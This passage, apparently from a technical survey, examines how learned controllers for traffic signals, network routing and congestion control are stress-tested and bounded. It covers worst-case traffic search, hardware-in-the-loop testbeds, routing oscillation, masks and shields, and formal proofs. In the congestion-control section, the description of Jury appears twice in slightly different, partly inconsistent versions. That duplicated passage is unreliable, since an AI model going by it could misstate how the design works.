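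The learned controllers stayed stable over a much wider range of demand than MaxPressure. MaxPressure was weakest along the corridor, where cars pass through several junctions and can be held up at each one. When a total of 2,800 cars per hour reached each junction from its four directions, travel times were shortest under the central controller and only slightly longer under the separate policies. The shared policy fell behind as corridor traffic increased, because the middle junction plays a different role from the two at the ends.

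This is encouraging for learned control, but the capacity region describes a simplified road with perfect measurements, and either can change. In the Tempe snow test, the benchmark cuts acceleration from 2.6 to 0.5 metres per second squared, so a car takes about 27 seconds to reach 30 mph instead of 5. The unmodified DQN let only 423 cars finish their trips in an hour, compared with 1,829 under a milder change in driving. Fixed timing had an average travel time of 221 seconds in the same snow, so the junction could probably have served far more of the traffic. The snow had shrunk the policy's capacity region much more than the junction's. This explanation also fits the benchmark's largest losses, which tended to occur on congested networks with less spare capacity.

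An operator can mark its normal, peak and event-day traffic on a map of the capacity region, then redraw the map for snow and for detectors out of service. Demand well inside the region on every map is safer than demand near an edge, even if the average travel time at both points is the same today.

### Traffic that the policy has not met

The pattern of demand can also change, for example when a closed road sends hundreds of drivers into a left turn that few normally use. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) tested such changes in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, using a more realistic controller than most simulation studies do.

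The intersection has the standard American layout of eight phases, with a left-turn phase and a through phase for each direction. The phases form two rings of four. One phase from each ring runs at a time, and a barrier keeps main-street phases from running with side-street phases, which leaves eight legal pairs. The policy picks a pair whenever the minimum green times and clearance times allow a change.

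The researchers trained one policy on a single traffic pattern, A, and another on three patterns, A, B and C. They compared both policies with actuated control, which they optimised separately for every test pattern using standard signal-timing software. This is a demanding baseline, because a real junction would still be running its old timings when an unexpected pattern arrived. They measured the difference between two patterns with an index borrowed from image comparison, where 0 means identical.

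| Test pattern | Difference from A | Difference from nearest of A, B and C | Result against actuated control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Both policies cut the average delay of every movement, by 11–32% |
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Both did better on most movements, but not westbound through traffic |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | The one-pattern policy did worse on eastbound traffic; the three-pattern policy did better on most movements |

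On a fourth pattern, F, the three-pattern policy did much better than the other on the busier movements.

Kwesiga and colleagues conclude that varied training makes a policy robust even to very different traffic. The third column suggests a narrower conclusion. Pattern D was very unlike the traffic the one-pattern policy had trained on, but it was fairly close to pattern B, which the three-pattern policy had trained on. No test traffic differed as much from the three-pattern policy's training as D did from the one-pattern policy's. The experiment supports training on the range of traffic that a junction is likely to get, but it does not show how a policy performs outside that range.

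The three-pattern policy also had slightly longer delays than actuated control on two left turns in pattern D, each used by only 60 cars per hour. This was probably because its reward was based only on the total delay at the junction.

Both policies received an exact count of the cars in every lane, and the researchers did not test demand below half of the junction's capacity or well above it. They list faulty data and failed sensors as future work. A policy that passes their test could still fail as DQN did in Bullhead City.

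### What a second simulator cannot settle

Testing a policy in a second simulator shows whether it relies on details of the first. Su and Deng (2026) compare SUMO with LightSim, which models traffic as a flow between sections of road rather than as individual cars. They report that learned and hand-written controllers ranked in the same order in both simulators, on layouts from single junctions to six real city networks. LightSim also trains policies three to seven times faster than SUMO, so a developer can use it to discard weak designs early.

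If two simulators rank controllers in the same order, that does not show that either one matches a real street. Even established simulators can give very different results. In Al Rafi and colleagues' results for the single junction in Hangzhou, the same fixed-time plan gave an average travel time of 552 seconds in CityFlow and 277 in SUMO, with no gap introduced. The researchers had calibrated the simulators to agree on the learned policies, but that agreement did not extend to the fixed-time plan.

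A simulated street also contains only the problems that someone thought to add. The benchmark has no pedestrians or lane closures, and it introduces one problem at a time, except when it mixes sensor faults. Real snow may slow cars and cover cameras at the same time. Cars can't crash in the simulation either, because SUMO brings them to an emergency stop when they would collide. The researchers instead counted cars that came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the car in front, which misses near-collisions between crossing vehicles.

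Some of the mitigation methods would be hard to use outside a simulator. Several need up to 100 hours on the "real" system while the policy is still learning. This is harmless when the "real" system is SUMO, but at an actual junction an unfinished policy could control live traffic for more than four days. The reported mitigation scores also come from the best five of up to 100 evaluations. This rule is deliberately generous, so a failure under it is stronger evidence than a success.

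### Adding a real signal controller

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces the simulated signal controller with a real one, the device that sits in a roadside cabinet, while the traffic remains simulated. The State of Oregon's *HILS Instruction Manual* explains that a simulator may lack a controller's more advanced functions, and that testing the device in a laboratory prevents expensive mistakes in the field.

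Most of these testbeds load a timing plan before the test begins, which doesn't suit a policy that picks phases as it goes along. Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, connected SUMO to a commercial controller with software that passes on each decision:

1. The policy receives the traffic state from SUMO and chooses the next phases, whether to switch, or how long the next green should last.
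2. The software converts this into a pair of phases, one from each ring, and checks the pair against a table of conflicts.
3. If an earlier change is still in progress, the software drops the request. Otherwise it sends the request to the controller in the standard American protocol for roadside equipment.
4. The controller runs its own yellow and red clearance, and the simulated cars obey the lights that it reports.
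5. The software keeps checking the lights until they match the request. If they don't match within a time limit, it stops sending commands until another program or a person starts a recovery.

It also stops if the controller repeatedly fails to respond, or if SUMO repeatedly takes longer than real time to calculate a step, because the simulated traffic and the real lights would then fall out of sync.

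This setup can reveal dropped requests, for example. In many simulators, every request takes effect. With real hardware, a policy that decides every 5 seconds would lose any request it made during a 5.6-second clearance, and it might then act as if the lights had changed. Clearance can also leave less green time than a policy expects. Song and colleagues trained policies that got 15 seconds of green after each 2-second amber. With 5.6 seconds of clearance in the same 17-second step, only 11.4 seconds of green would remain, about a quarter less.

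Computing time is less of an obstacle for traffic signals than it was for NVIDIA's network cards. Zhang and colleagues measured an average delay of under a millisecond within their software, while a signal takes seconds to change.

Kwesiga and colleagues' conflict table shows how easily a mistake can enter this layer. They write that a 1 marks a pair of conflicting phases, but the printed table has a 1 for exactly the eight pairs they list as compatible. This is presumably an error in the write-up, since the testbed carried out its commands. Software that followed the printed table would reject every legal pair. A test on the real device would reveal that within minutes, but a simulator with the same table built in might not.

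Zhang and colleagues call their testbed the first for this kind of control. That is debatable, because *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024), from the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT), describes an earlier testbed in which MaxPressure operated a commercial controller. According to MnDOT, researchers had by then tested MaxPressure extensively in simulation, but nobody had tried it on actual signals in the United States.

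Real hardware runs in real time, so it is useful for testing a finished policy but much too slow for training one. The 5,000 simulated hours that Kwesiga and colleagues used would take about seven months on hardware. Their final test of ten two-hour runs would take 20 hours per traffic pattern, which is practical for a short list of conditions that includes peak traffic, an unfamiliar pattern, snow and a few failed detectors.

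Zhang and colleagues' setup doesn't address the observation gap, because the policy gets its traffic data directly from SUMO. A tester can narrow that gap by having simulated cars trigger simulated detectors and giving the policy only those signals, but the cars still behave as SUMO's programmers expected. To find out how a policy responds to real traffic and detector faults, an operator has to feed it live data from the junction, at first in an open-loop test, in which its decisions aren't sent to the lights.

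## Checking learned routing for oscillation and worst cases

An open-loop test of a routing controller can't show how rerouting traffic changes the next measurement. That feedback can make traffic swing between paths even when each decision looks sensible.

### Why traffic swings between two paths

Suppose two equal paths carry 60 and 40 units of traffic, a difference *d* of 20. At regular intervals, the sources look at the latest measurement and together move *k* times the difference from the busier path to the other. The busier path loses *kd* and the other gains *kd*, so

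new difference = d − 2kd = d(1 − 2k)

The load on the first path then develops like this:

| k | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60 | 55 | 52.5 | 51.25 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 45 | 52.5 | 48.75 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 1.25 | 60 | 35 | 72.5 | 16.25 |

At k = 1 the paths swap loads forever. Above 1 the swings grow until one path carries everything.

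This can happen without anyone choosing a high *k*. A single controller that moves ten units balances the paths. If two controllers each move ten units without allowing for the other, 20 units move and *k* is 1. With three controllers, 30 units move and *k* is 1.5. The same arithmetic applies to any programs that react to the same signal, including AI agents.

Old measurements make oscillation more likely. If the sources react to the difference from one interval earlier, *k* = 0.5 no longer balances the paths, and the first path's load cycles through 60, 50, 40, 40, 50, 60 indefinitely. The swings die out only if *k* is below 0.5, half the previous limit.

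### The ARPANET's delay-based routing

The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had this problem in the 1980s. From 1979, each node measured the average delay on its outgoing links over ten seconds and announced any significant change to all the others. Every node then sent its packets along the path with the lowest total delay. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) explains that this worked in light traffic, when delay depended mostly on a link's length and speed. In heavy traffic, delay depended mostly on the queue for the link, which changed when nodes rerouted their packets.

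A busy link could look 20 times less attractive than an idle one of the same speed, and all nodes recalculated their routes at almost the same time. If two links joined two regions, nearly all the traffic would switch from the busy link to the other at once and slow it down, so half the capacity between the regions was idle at any time.

The engineers' revision of July 1987 changed only the cost that each link announced:

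- A link's cost stayed flat until the link was about half full, and could never exceed three times the cost of an idle link.
- Each announcement could raise or lower the cost by only a little more than half the idle cost.
- The calculation averaged new measurements with earlier ones.
- A link that came back into service started at its highest cost, so traffic returned to it gradually.

These limits lower *k*. In Khanna and Zinky's model of the network, an average link at 75% load would have had a routing cost four times that of other links under the old rule, and would have lost over 90% of its traffic. Under the new rule, its cost would be twice that of other links, and it would lose less than 30% of its traffic. Traffic could still oscillate, but only within a limited range.

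Between May and August 1987, the average round-trip delay at peak hours fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, although traffic grew by 13%. Some of the improvement came from traffic travelling shorter distances in August. The drawback of the revision was that packets no longer always took the fastest path when the network was quiet.

Navigation apps can cause the same swings on roads. Suppose a motorway jam delays drivers by ten minutes, and a parallel street has room for 300 extra cars an hour. If an app diverts 900 cars an hour, the queue on the street grows by 600 an hour. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a driver who joins them will wait 20 minutes to avoid a ten-minute jam. The app detects this delay only once its users are stuck in it and more are on their way. It could cap diversions at the street's spare capacity, but two apps that each sent 300 cars an hour would still overload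 the street. Minimising users' travel times also leaves out the effects on people who live there.

### What DOTE, Teal and FIGRET learn

Most learned traffic engineering chooses routes based on demand, the amount of traffic to be sent between each pair of places, rather than delay. This weakens the feedback loop, because moving traffic to another path doesn't change how much of it there is. The loop returns when a link overloads, because senders then slow down and the measured traffic falls below demand.

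A conventional system uses a forecast to choose how to split traffic across routes, usually to minimise the busiest link's load as a percentage of capacity. *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (Perry, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) shows why a good forecast can still give bad routes. In its example, scaled up here to links of 6 Gbps, two cities, A and B, send traffic to D. Each has a direct link to D and a detour through C, and the two detours share the link from C to D. Half the time A sends 10 Gbps and B sends 5, and the rest of the time A sends 5 and B sends 10.

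Average demand is 7.5 Gbps per city. The best plan for that average puts two thirds of each city's traffic on its direct link, but when a city sends 10 Gbps, this puts 6.67 Gbps on a 6 Gbps link and overloads it. Putting 60% on the direct links works in both cases, since the busier direct link carries 6 Gbps and the shared link carries 40% of the 15 Gbps total, which is also 6 Gbps.

Their system, DOTE, learns such splits without forecasting traffic. A neural network takes the last 12 traffic measurements and outputs the share of traffic to send along each path. Training applies those shares to the traffic that came next in the record, calculates the load on the busiest link, and adjusts the neural network to lower that load. Training doesn't need trial and error because the effect of a small change in any share can be calculated directly, and Perry and colleagues call reinforcement learning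 "overkill" here. They report results almost as good as those of a planner that knows the future traffic. They also prove that the method reaches the best possible average performance, given unlimited data and traffic whose statistics don't change.

*Teal* (2022) describes a system designed to compute traffic splits faster than conventional solvers, which can take too long on a large network, particularly after a link fails. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposes the splits, and a few steps of a conventional algorithm then repair any that break the capacity limits. Teal takes the demand figures as given, so the quality of its results depends on their accuracy.

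FIGRET adds protection against sudden bursts of traffic. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *FIGRET*, illustrate the trade-off with three places joined by links of capacity 2. Each pair normally exchanges 1 unit, but a burst raises this to 4. The table gives the load on the busiest link:

| Split | Normal traffic | Burst from B to C | Burst from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything takes the direct link | 50% | 200% | 200% |
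| Half of everything takes the detour | 75% | 150% | 150% |
| Only B-to-C traffic is split, with 37.5% on the detour | 69% | 125% | 219% |

The last plan is best if only B-to-C traffic is likely to burst. FIGRET learns such plans by adding a penalty to DOTE's objective. The penalty is larger for pairs whose traffic varied more in the past, which encourages FIGRET to spread their traffic more widely. On two networks with bursty traffic, serious congestion from bursts was 41% and 54% less frequent than with DOTE, and the average load on the busiest link was about 5% lower. The risk, which the table also shows, is that a pair whose traffic has been steady gets the least protection, so its first burst does the most damage.

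### Failed links and unfamiliar traffic

A link failure removes some of the paths that the neural network learned to use. DOTE shares out the lost traffic in proportion to the remaining splits, so 60%, 30% and 10% become 0%, 75% and 25% if the first path fails. If the remaining paths share a link, every possible split may overload it. *ReWeave* (Guan, Qiu and Zhao, 2025) gives an example with four paths and a demand of 1.2 units, where one link failure leaves three paths that all cross a link of capacity 1.

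ReWeave uses a hand-written rule that has the routers at either end of the failed link send traffic around it on prepared detours. This keeps the original path available to the neural network, so its traffic splits remain usable without retraining. In simulations of large networks, the rule lowered the average load on the busiest link by 10–20% compared with HARP, an earlier system that reallocates traffic centrally, and lowered the load by 30–41% in the worst failures.

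A language model can also take in a description of the failure. *LMTE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses part of Meta's Llama 3 model with its parameters frozen. Small trained neural networks convert the traffic history and the network map into a form the language model accepts, and a text prompt describes the task and any links that are down. Another small neural network turns the output directly into traffic splits, so the model doesn't write out any reasoning. Removing the prompt raised the load on the busiest link by 8–15%.

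Yuan and colleagues also tested how well systems trained on old traffic perform on later traffic. On GÉANT, the European research network, they trained LMTE and FIGRET on separate quarters of the record and compared each with the same system trained on the first three quarters together. When trained on only the oldest quarter, LMTE did 15% worse and FIGRET 21% worse. When trained on only the next quarter, which was closer in time to the test, they did 17% and 31% worse. The age of the data is therefore a poor guide to whether a model needs retraining, and operators should compare the traffic itself.

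Learned routing may cope better with unfamiliar networks than with unfamiliar traffic. *Traffic Engineering in Large-scale Networks with Generalizable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes TELGEN, which learns to imitate the steps of a classical solver instead of memorising good answers for one network. It came within 3% of the optimum on networks with two to twenty times as many nodes as the largest one in training.

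### Controllers that work separately

A central controller is slow to react, and one fault in it can affect the whole network. *MATE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each edge router its own learned policy, which uses only local measurements. It trains the policies together and scores each one by comparing its decision with alternatives while holding the other routers' decisions fixed. Without these individual scores, training ended with the busiest link 40% above the optimum, compared with about 10% with them. On a testbed across several Chinese cities, MATE stayed within 10% of the optimum in up to 90% of cases, but an operator would also want to know how bad the other cases were.

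When a link fails, MATE's routers feed their policies an artificially high load for that link, such as 1,000%, to steer traffic away. A policy may not respond correctly if its training didn't include such values. Failing every link in turn on a test network would show whether it does.

Separate controllers can also overload a link because their measurements differ slightly. Some cloud companies have divided their networks into slices with independent controllers, so that a fault affects only one slice. Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering*, found that on one such network, controllers' demand estimates for the same period differed by more than 10% for a quarter of all pairs. The controllers used conventional optimisation, which can produce a completely different solution after a tiny change in its input. In one example,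 a controller plans to send 100 Gbps over a northern route and 50 Gbps over a southern one, while another controller plans the reverse. A router in the second slice then receives 100 Gbps on a route where its controller reserved 50 Gbps. Such conflicts loaded links up to 30% beyond capacity.

Devraj and colleagues fix this by adding the squares of all link loads, times a small weight, to the quantity that each controller minimises. If one of two links is full and the other empty, the squares add up to 1, but if both are half full, they add up to only 0.5. This removes ties between very different plans, so the best plan shifts gradually as demand changes. In the worst cases, the fix cut excess traffic to a fourteenth of what an existing decentralised system produced. On a large content provider's network, the controllers still carried at least 99.5% of what an ideal central controller could.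 *DeeP-TE* (2025) similarly adds a penalty for changing routes to the objective so that routes adapt gradually.

Neither remedy depends on learning. Devraj and colleagues state that no operator had yet put deep learning into production for traffic engineering, which they blame on models that generalise poorly and are hard to interpret. Companies don't always publish what they run, so this is informed opinion rather than a complete count.

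An operator can check a learned policy for both problems before deployment. To find sudden jumps, the operator can change each demand estimate by 10% and record how much the traffic splits change. To find oscillation, the operator can start a simulated network from an uneven split, let senders slow down on overloaded links, and feed the measurements back to the policy with a realistic delay. If the difference between paths doesn't shrink from one interval to the next, the policy is reacting too strongly. Replaying recorded traffic can't reveal oscillation, because the recording stays the same whatever the policy does.

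### Searching for the worst traffic pattern

Developers usually report average results on traffic from the same source as the training data. An average can hide rare but serious failures. A system that delivers all traffic 99% of the time and half of it the rest of the time still averages 99.5% delivery, even though it loses half the traffic for about 14 minutes a day.

A worst-case search looks for those failures directly. Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, in *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, used one to find traffic for which a leading learned system did six times worse than the optimum, far worse than its developers had found. Their tool needs some access to the system's internals. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, present one called LENS that needs only the system's answers:

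1. LENS starts from an ordinary table of demands between all pairs of places.
2. A search policy changes several of the demands. If the new table breaks limits that the operator has set, LENS moves it to the nearest one that doesn't.
3. LENS runs both the system under test and a conventional solver on the new table. The difference in the traffic they carry is the search policy's reward.
4. After many such steps, LENS works out which demands contribute most to the difference, freezes them, and continues the search on the rest.

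Alizadeh and colleagues trained their own versions of LMTE and Teal for a model of Google's B4 network. Both scored above 99.5% on ordinary test traffic. The table gives the largest shortfalls that LENS found, as a share of the network's total link capacity:

| System | No limits on demand | Demands within the training range |
|---|---|---|
| LMTE | 57.5% | 15.4% |
| Teal | 64.7% | 9.4% |

The second column matters more to an operator because neither the total demand nor any single demand there exceeded its maximum in the training data. The losses are at least as large when measured as a share of traffic, because every unit of traffic uses capacity on at least one link and often several.

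The worst result in the test set can also greatly understate how badly a system can perform. Alizadeh and colleagues used LENS on a language model that assigns graphics processors to jobs. The model's largest shortfall in the ordinary test set was 4 units of throughput, but the LENS search found a shortfall of more than 100 units on problems that resembled the training data.

These results don't show how often such traffic occurs. LMTE and Teal were trained on synthetic traffic from a formula that spreads demand smoothly according to the size of each place. A pattern that concentrates demand on a few pairs can stay within the limits and still be unlike anything in training. Training on real traffic might have prepared the systems for more such patterns, or the patterns might never arise on a particular network.

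The limits can also be too narrow. Perry and colleagues found that customer traffic between two points on Microsoft's network could exceed 100 times its average for long stretches. A search capped at last month's maximum would miss the next such surge. An operator could run the search both within the recorded range and with limits based on its largest past surges, then check its records for traffic resembling the worst patterns it finds.

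The way some systems enforce capacity limits can cause large losses. If any link is overloaded, they divide all traffic by the same factor so that it fits. *NeuroRisk* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with several links of capacity 1 and one of capacity 100. If the plan puts 1.5 units on one of the small links, the system divides all traffic by 1.5, and the large link, if full, loses about 33 units to remove an excess of half a unit elsewhere. DOTE uses this kind of scaling when its goal is to carry as much traffic as possible. NeuroRisk avoids it by reserving capacity separately on each link.

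Hand-written rules have bad cases too, so an operator should run the same search on its current system. *CCLab* (2026) reports that under the most damaging patterns of changing bandwidth that a search could find, the learned congestion controllers Orca and Canopy lost about 12% and 7% of their link use, less than the hand-written controllers did. That test measured only how well a controller filled the link, which was never Orca's main weakness. A search for patterns that starve a competing Cubic flow might rank the controllers differently. In *CCLab*'s tests, patterns found for one controller sometimes did more damage to another, so it helps to keep every bad pattern and try it on each new version of a controller and on its rivals.

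Engineers can calculate the true worst case for some hand-written routing rules. LENS matched the calculated worst case for one such rule, which sends small demands along the shortest path and optimises only the large ones. Large neural networks usually have no calculated worst case to compare with, so the worst pattern a search finds shows only that the loss could be at least that large, and ruling out a larger loss requires a formal proof.

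## Limiting what a learned controller can do

A search for bad cases never finds all of them, so operators also limit what a policy can do in service. Training alone is a weak way to do this. The standard method maximises the reward while keeping the average level of unsafe behaviour below a threshold, which still allows individual failures. A traffic signal that makes a decision every 10 seconds makes 8,640 a day. If 0.1% of those decisions show conflicting greens, that is about nine a day, and the policy may still meet its threshold. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes that limits which must hold at every step are hard to learn, and that designers often enforce them with a filter outside the policy.

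Operators have five main ways to bound a policy:

| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask or shield | No decision breaks a listed rule | Engineers must write the rules and track the system's state exactly | A rule is missing or wrong |
| Layered authority | A trusted device makes the final decision | Extra equipment and rejected requests | A legal but harmful decision passes every check |
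| Hybrid design | The policy only adjusts hand-written rules or chooses among them | Less room for improvement | The adjustment undoes what made the rule safe |
| Formal proof | A property holds for every input in a defined set | Long computations, even for small neural networks | The property or the set is the wrong one |
| Fallback controller | A simpler controller takes over when the policy looks unreliable | Worse performance in ordinary conditions | The trigger misses the problem, or the fallback uses the same bad data |

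### Masks and shields at a junction

Action masking removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, whereas a shield, one kind of safety guard, replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one after the policy has made it.

The standard American junction has eight phases, two of which run at a time. Suppose the minimum green is 10 seconds and the maximum is 50. Eastbound and westbound through traffic both have green, but the eastbound green started earlier.

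| Situation | Rule applied | Pairs of phases left |
|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | None | 28 |
| At all times | No conflicting movements | 8 |
| Eastbound green for 12 seconds, westbound for 6 | Westbound must continue | 2 |
| Eastbound green for 16 seconds, westbound for 10 | Either may end | 8 |
| Eastbound green for 50 seconds, westbound for 44 | Eastbound must end | 6 |

In the third row, the policy can only keep both through movements or replace the eastbound one with the westbound left turn, whatever its neural network outputs.

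These rules still don't guarantee the side street a green light, because the policy can alternate forever between through traffic and left turns on the main road without exceeding any phase's maximum. Conventional controllers avoid this by serving the phases in a fixed order. If a policy can pick phases in any order, its mask needs another rule, such as a deadline for serving each waiting car.

A mask that enforces deadlines has to look ahead, because one that checks only the next step could reach a point where every option breaks a rule. Suppose two cars arrive on the side street together, need phases that can't run at the same time, and must each get a green within 120 seconds. Every change takes 5.6 seconds of clearance, and every green lasts at least 10 seconds. If the mask first intervenes 110 seconds after the cars arrive, one gets its green at 115.6 seconds and the other at 131.2,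 which is too late. To meet both deadlines, the mask has to force the first change by 98.8 seconds.

In *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Sachweh, Haritz and Liebig (2024) took the rules from a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. Their net has a single token in a place called "Safe". Turning a group of lanes green takes the token, and turning the group red returns it, so only one group can be green at a time. Engineers can check such a diagram exhaustively without analysing the neural network.

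They tested the idea on one simulated four-way junction. The policy had nine actions: turn one of four groups of lanes green, turn one of them red, or do nothing. One version, based on the DQN method, could request any action, and a shield replaced invalid requests with "do nothing". The other considered only valid actions, both when choosing and when learning. Sachweh and colleagues trained each version with 256 reward settings and ran the best two of each 200 times:

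| Controller | Invalid requests | Average wait (time steps) |
|---|---|---|
| DQN behind a shield | 35% and 39% | 7.2 and 7.6 |
| DQN with built-in constraints | 0% and 0% | 6.6 and 6.9 |
| Two fixed cycles | 0% and 0% | 17.2 and 24.5 |

Training did not discourage the shielded policy from making invalid requests, because the reward did not penalise them and the shield turned each one into "do nothing", which keeps the current green. While one group has green, seven of the nine actions are invalid, and all seven have this harmless effect. Invalid requests would be dangerous if someone later removed the shield or moved the policy to a junction without one.

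The fixed cycles are a weak baseline because their greens last only one or two time steps. The net also encodes only which greens conflict. It has no minimum green or clearance time, and Sachweh and colleagues leave nets with timing for future work.

Any mask or shield also depends on an accurate record of what the lights are doing, which a dropped request can spoil.

### Letting a trusted controller decide

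An operator can also let the policy recommend a phase and leave the decision to a conventional signal controller. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, built such a system at a junction in an unnamed city. MDRC itself is a neural network that repairs faulty sensor data. A request passes through several layers:

1. Four radars detect vehicles, and a roadside computer works out how many are moving and waiting in each lane.
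2. MDRC, running on a server, fills in readings that a separate fault detector has marked as unreliable.
3. An existing control program, FuzzyLight, recommends a phase.
4. The roadside computer checks the signal controller's status, the phase number and the timing rules.
5. The commercial signal controller receives the request and enforces its own phase and timing rules.

In a 9.16-hour run, the system completed 32,389 one-second cycles and produced a decision in 99.79% of them, missing about 70. Scattered misses should do little harm because the commercial controller can continue without a recommendation. A single 70-second gap would be more serious, so an operator should ask for the longest gap as well as the percentage.

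None of the recommendations was outside the signal plan. That is a good result for the control program, but it means the run did not test whether the later layers would stop a bad phase number. Even if every second were an independent trial, zero errors in 32,000 seconds would be compatible with a true rate of one error every three hours. Testing the guard requires deliberately sending it illegal requests.

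Li and colleagues estimate the processing time at 38 milliseconds per cycle by adding 28 milliseconds for MDRC, measured separately, to 10 milliseconds for the rest of the system. The run therefore shows that the data path works but provides little evidence about repairing faulty data during live operation.

MDRC's repair step was tested on an hour of recorded data from twelve detector channels at a real junction. With half the channels disabled, MDRC estimated the missing readings from the other channels, the previous four seconds of data and the last signal phase. The estimates followed the true traffic much more closely than the incomplete data did. No controller acted on the estimates, so the test does not show whether they would have improved traffic flow.

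In simulations with half the sensors out, MDRC, which replaces lost data with plausible estimates, cut the average travel time under a version of MaxPressure from 1,060 to 432 seconds on one set of traffic from Jinan in China. Fixed timing, which needs no sensors, achieved 428 seconds. Across three controllers and five sets of traffic, fixed timing beat the controller with repaired data in 6 of 15 cases. Estimating lost data can therefore be worse than switching to a controller that doesn't need it.

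A conflict monitor is a separate device in the roadside cabinet that backs up the signal controller by measuring the voltage on the lamp circuits. If two conflicting movements have green at once, it disconnects the controller and sets the lights flashing. Engineers configure it separately, so it can catch an error in the software's conflict table, such as reversed ones and zeros. Li and colleagues do not describe a conflict monitor in their system. Neither the monitor nor the timing checks before it can detect that a legal green is serving an empty road.

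### Building on a hand-written controller

In congestion control, designers often limit a policy by combining it with an existing rule. The limit can be loose. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, give the formula for Orca, the hybrid of a learned policy and Cubic:

window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window

The policy outputs a value of *a* between −1 and 1, so it can set the window anywhere from a quarter to four times Cubic's value. If Cubic computes a window of 100 packets, Orca can raise it to 400. If Cubic then continues from that larger window, the next decision could raise it to 1,600. This helps explain how Orca could take almost all the bandwidth from an ordinary Cubic flow in the Sussex tests, even though Orca itself uses Cubic.

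In Jury, a newer design, the neural network outputs a range of changes to a flow's sending rate, and a fixed rule picks one from that range based on the flow's share of the link. If the range runs from −5% to +10%, a flow using most of the link might get −5% and a small flow +10%.

In Jury, the neural network outputs a range of changes to the sending rate, and a fixed rule chooses within that range based on the flow's estimated share of the link. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a fixed rule sets the limits and the policy chooses within them. If the neural network outputs a range from +5% to +10%, even a flow that already has most of the link speeds up. Jury's fairness therefore depends on sensible ranges and an accurate estimate of the flow's share, and the fixed rule does not guarantee either.

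According to Mazilu and colleagues, ORC runs BBR alongside a policy that learns while in use, to stop the policy from trying actions that would perform worse than BBR. *Mowgli* (Netravali, 2025) reports that many video-conferencing services have rejected learned rate control because calls get worse while the controller trains. *Mowgli* avoids live experiments by learning from logs that the service's existing controller has already produced. In ORC, BBR limits the damage to ORC's own performance, but a flow that performs at least as well as BBR can still crowd out other traffic. In one test, BBRv3 took 89% of a link it shared with Cubic.

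Mutant (Pappone, Sacco and Esposito, 2025) switches among existing congestion controllers, using a short list chosen in advance, and never sets a rate itself. It chooses with a contextual bandit, a learning method that estimates the immediate reward of each option in the current conditions but doesn't plan ahead. When another controller looks better, Mutant freezes the state of the current one and hands over. Pappone and colleagues report lower delay and higher throughput than earlier learned designs, with negligible harm to competing flows. Oracle's *bpftune using reinforcement learning in bpf* describes an automatic tuning tool for Linux that similarly uses learning to pick a congestion controller.

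Limiting a learned controller to choosing among established rules helps keep out strange new behaviour, since engineers can study each rule's record. But if the reward covers only a flow's own throughput and delay, the highest-reward choice next to a Cubic flow may be the rule that takes the most bandwidth from it. Frequent switching may also produce behaviour that none of the rules has on its own.

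A learned policy has even less freedom when it only adjusts another controller's settings. Ketabi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Optimizing Congestion Control in Data Centers*, used learning to tune BBR's parameters. They report that flows settled 2.7 times faster and round-trip times fell by 40% compared with fixed parameters. The range allowed for each parameter limits what the policy can do, and engineers can test both ends of that range before deployment.

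### Proving a property for a set of inputs

A test checks individual inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a set, including values between the tested ones. Consider a toy congestion controller that uses the last two delay measurements, both scaled from 0 to 1. It changes its window by

2.5 × max(0, previous − latest) − (previous + latest − 1)

An engineer wants to prove that the window never grows when both delays are between 0.75 and 1. Interval bound propagation, a quick method, calculates the range of each part of the change in the window separately. The first part is at most 2.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and the second subtracts at least 0.5. This gives an upper bound of 0.125 on the change, and the proof fails because a bound above zero does not rule out growth.

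The property is in fact true. The first part is largest when the delays are 1 and 0.75, but the second then subtracts 0.75, giving −0.125. The method overestimated the result because it combined values that can't occur together. Splitting the previous delay at 0.875 solves this:

| Previous delay | Largest first part | Smallest amount subtracted | Upper bound on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.3125 | 0.5 | −0.1875 |
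| 0.875 to 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 |

Both bounds are zero or less, so the window doesn't grow for any of the infinitely many inputs in the set. But a failed proof doesn't mean the controller breaks the rule.

Yang and colleagues used this method while training a version of Orca, which they first called C3 and later Canopy. They had found that random noise of up to 5% in Orca's delay measurements could make it leave much of a link unused. A quarter of C3's training reward measures how close the policy is to provably satisfying one of these properties:

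- **Performance:** the window must not grow after a run of high delays or shrink after a run of low ones.
- **Robustness:** a 5% error in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

At every step, the tests of C3 divided the range of possible delays into 50 pieces and checked whether the property could be proved for each. For the high-delay half of the performance property, C3 passed on every piece in 50–66% of steps, about two to four times as often as Orca. For the low-delay half, it did so in 62–71% of steps. A second model, trained for robustness, passed in 44–70% of steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca.

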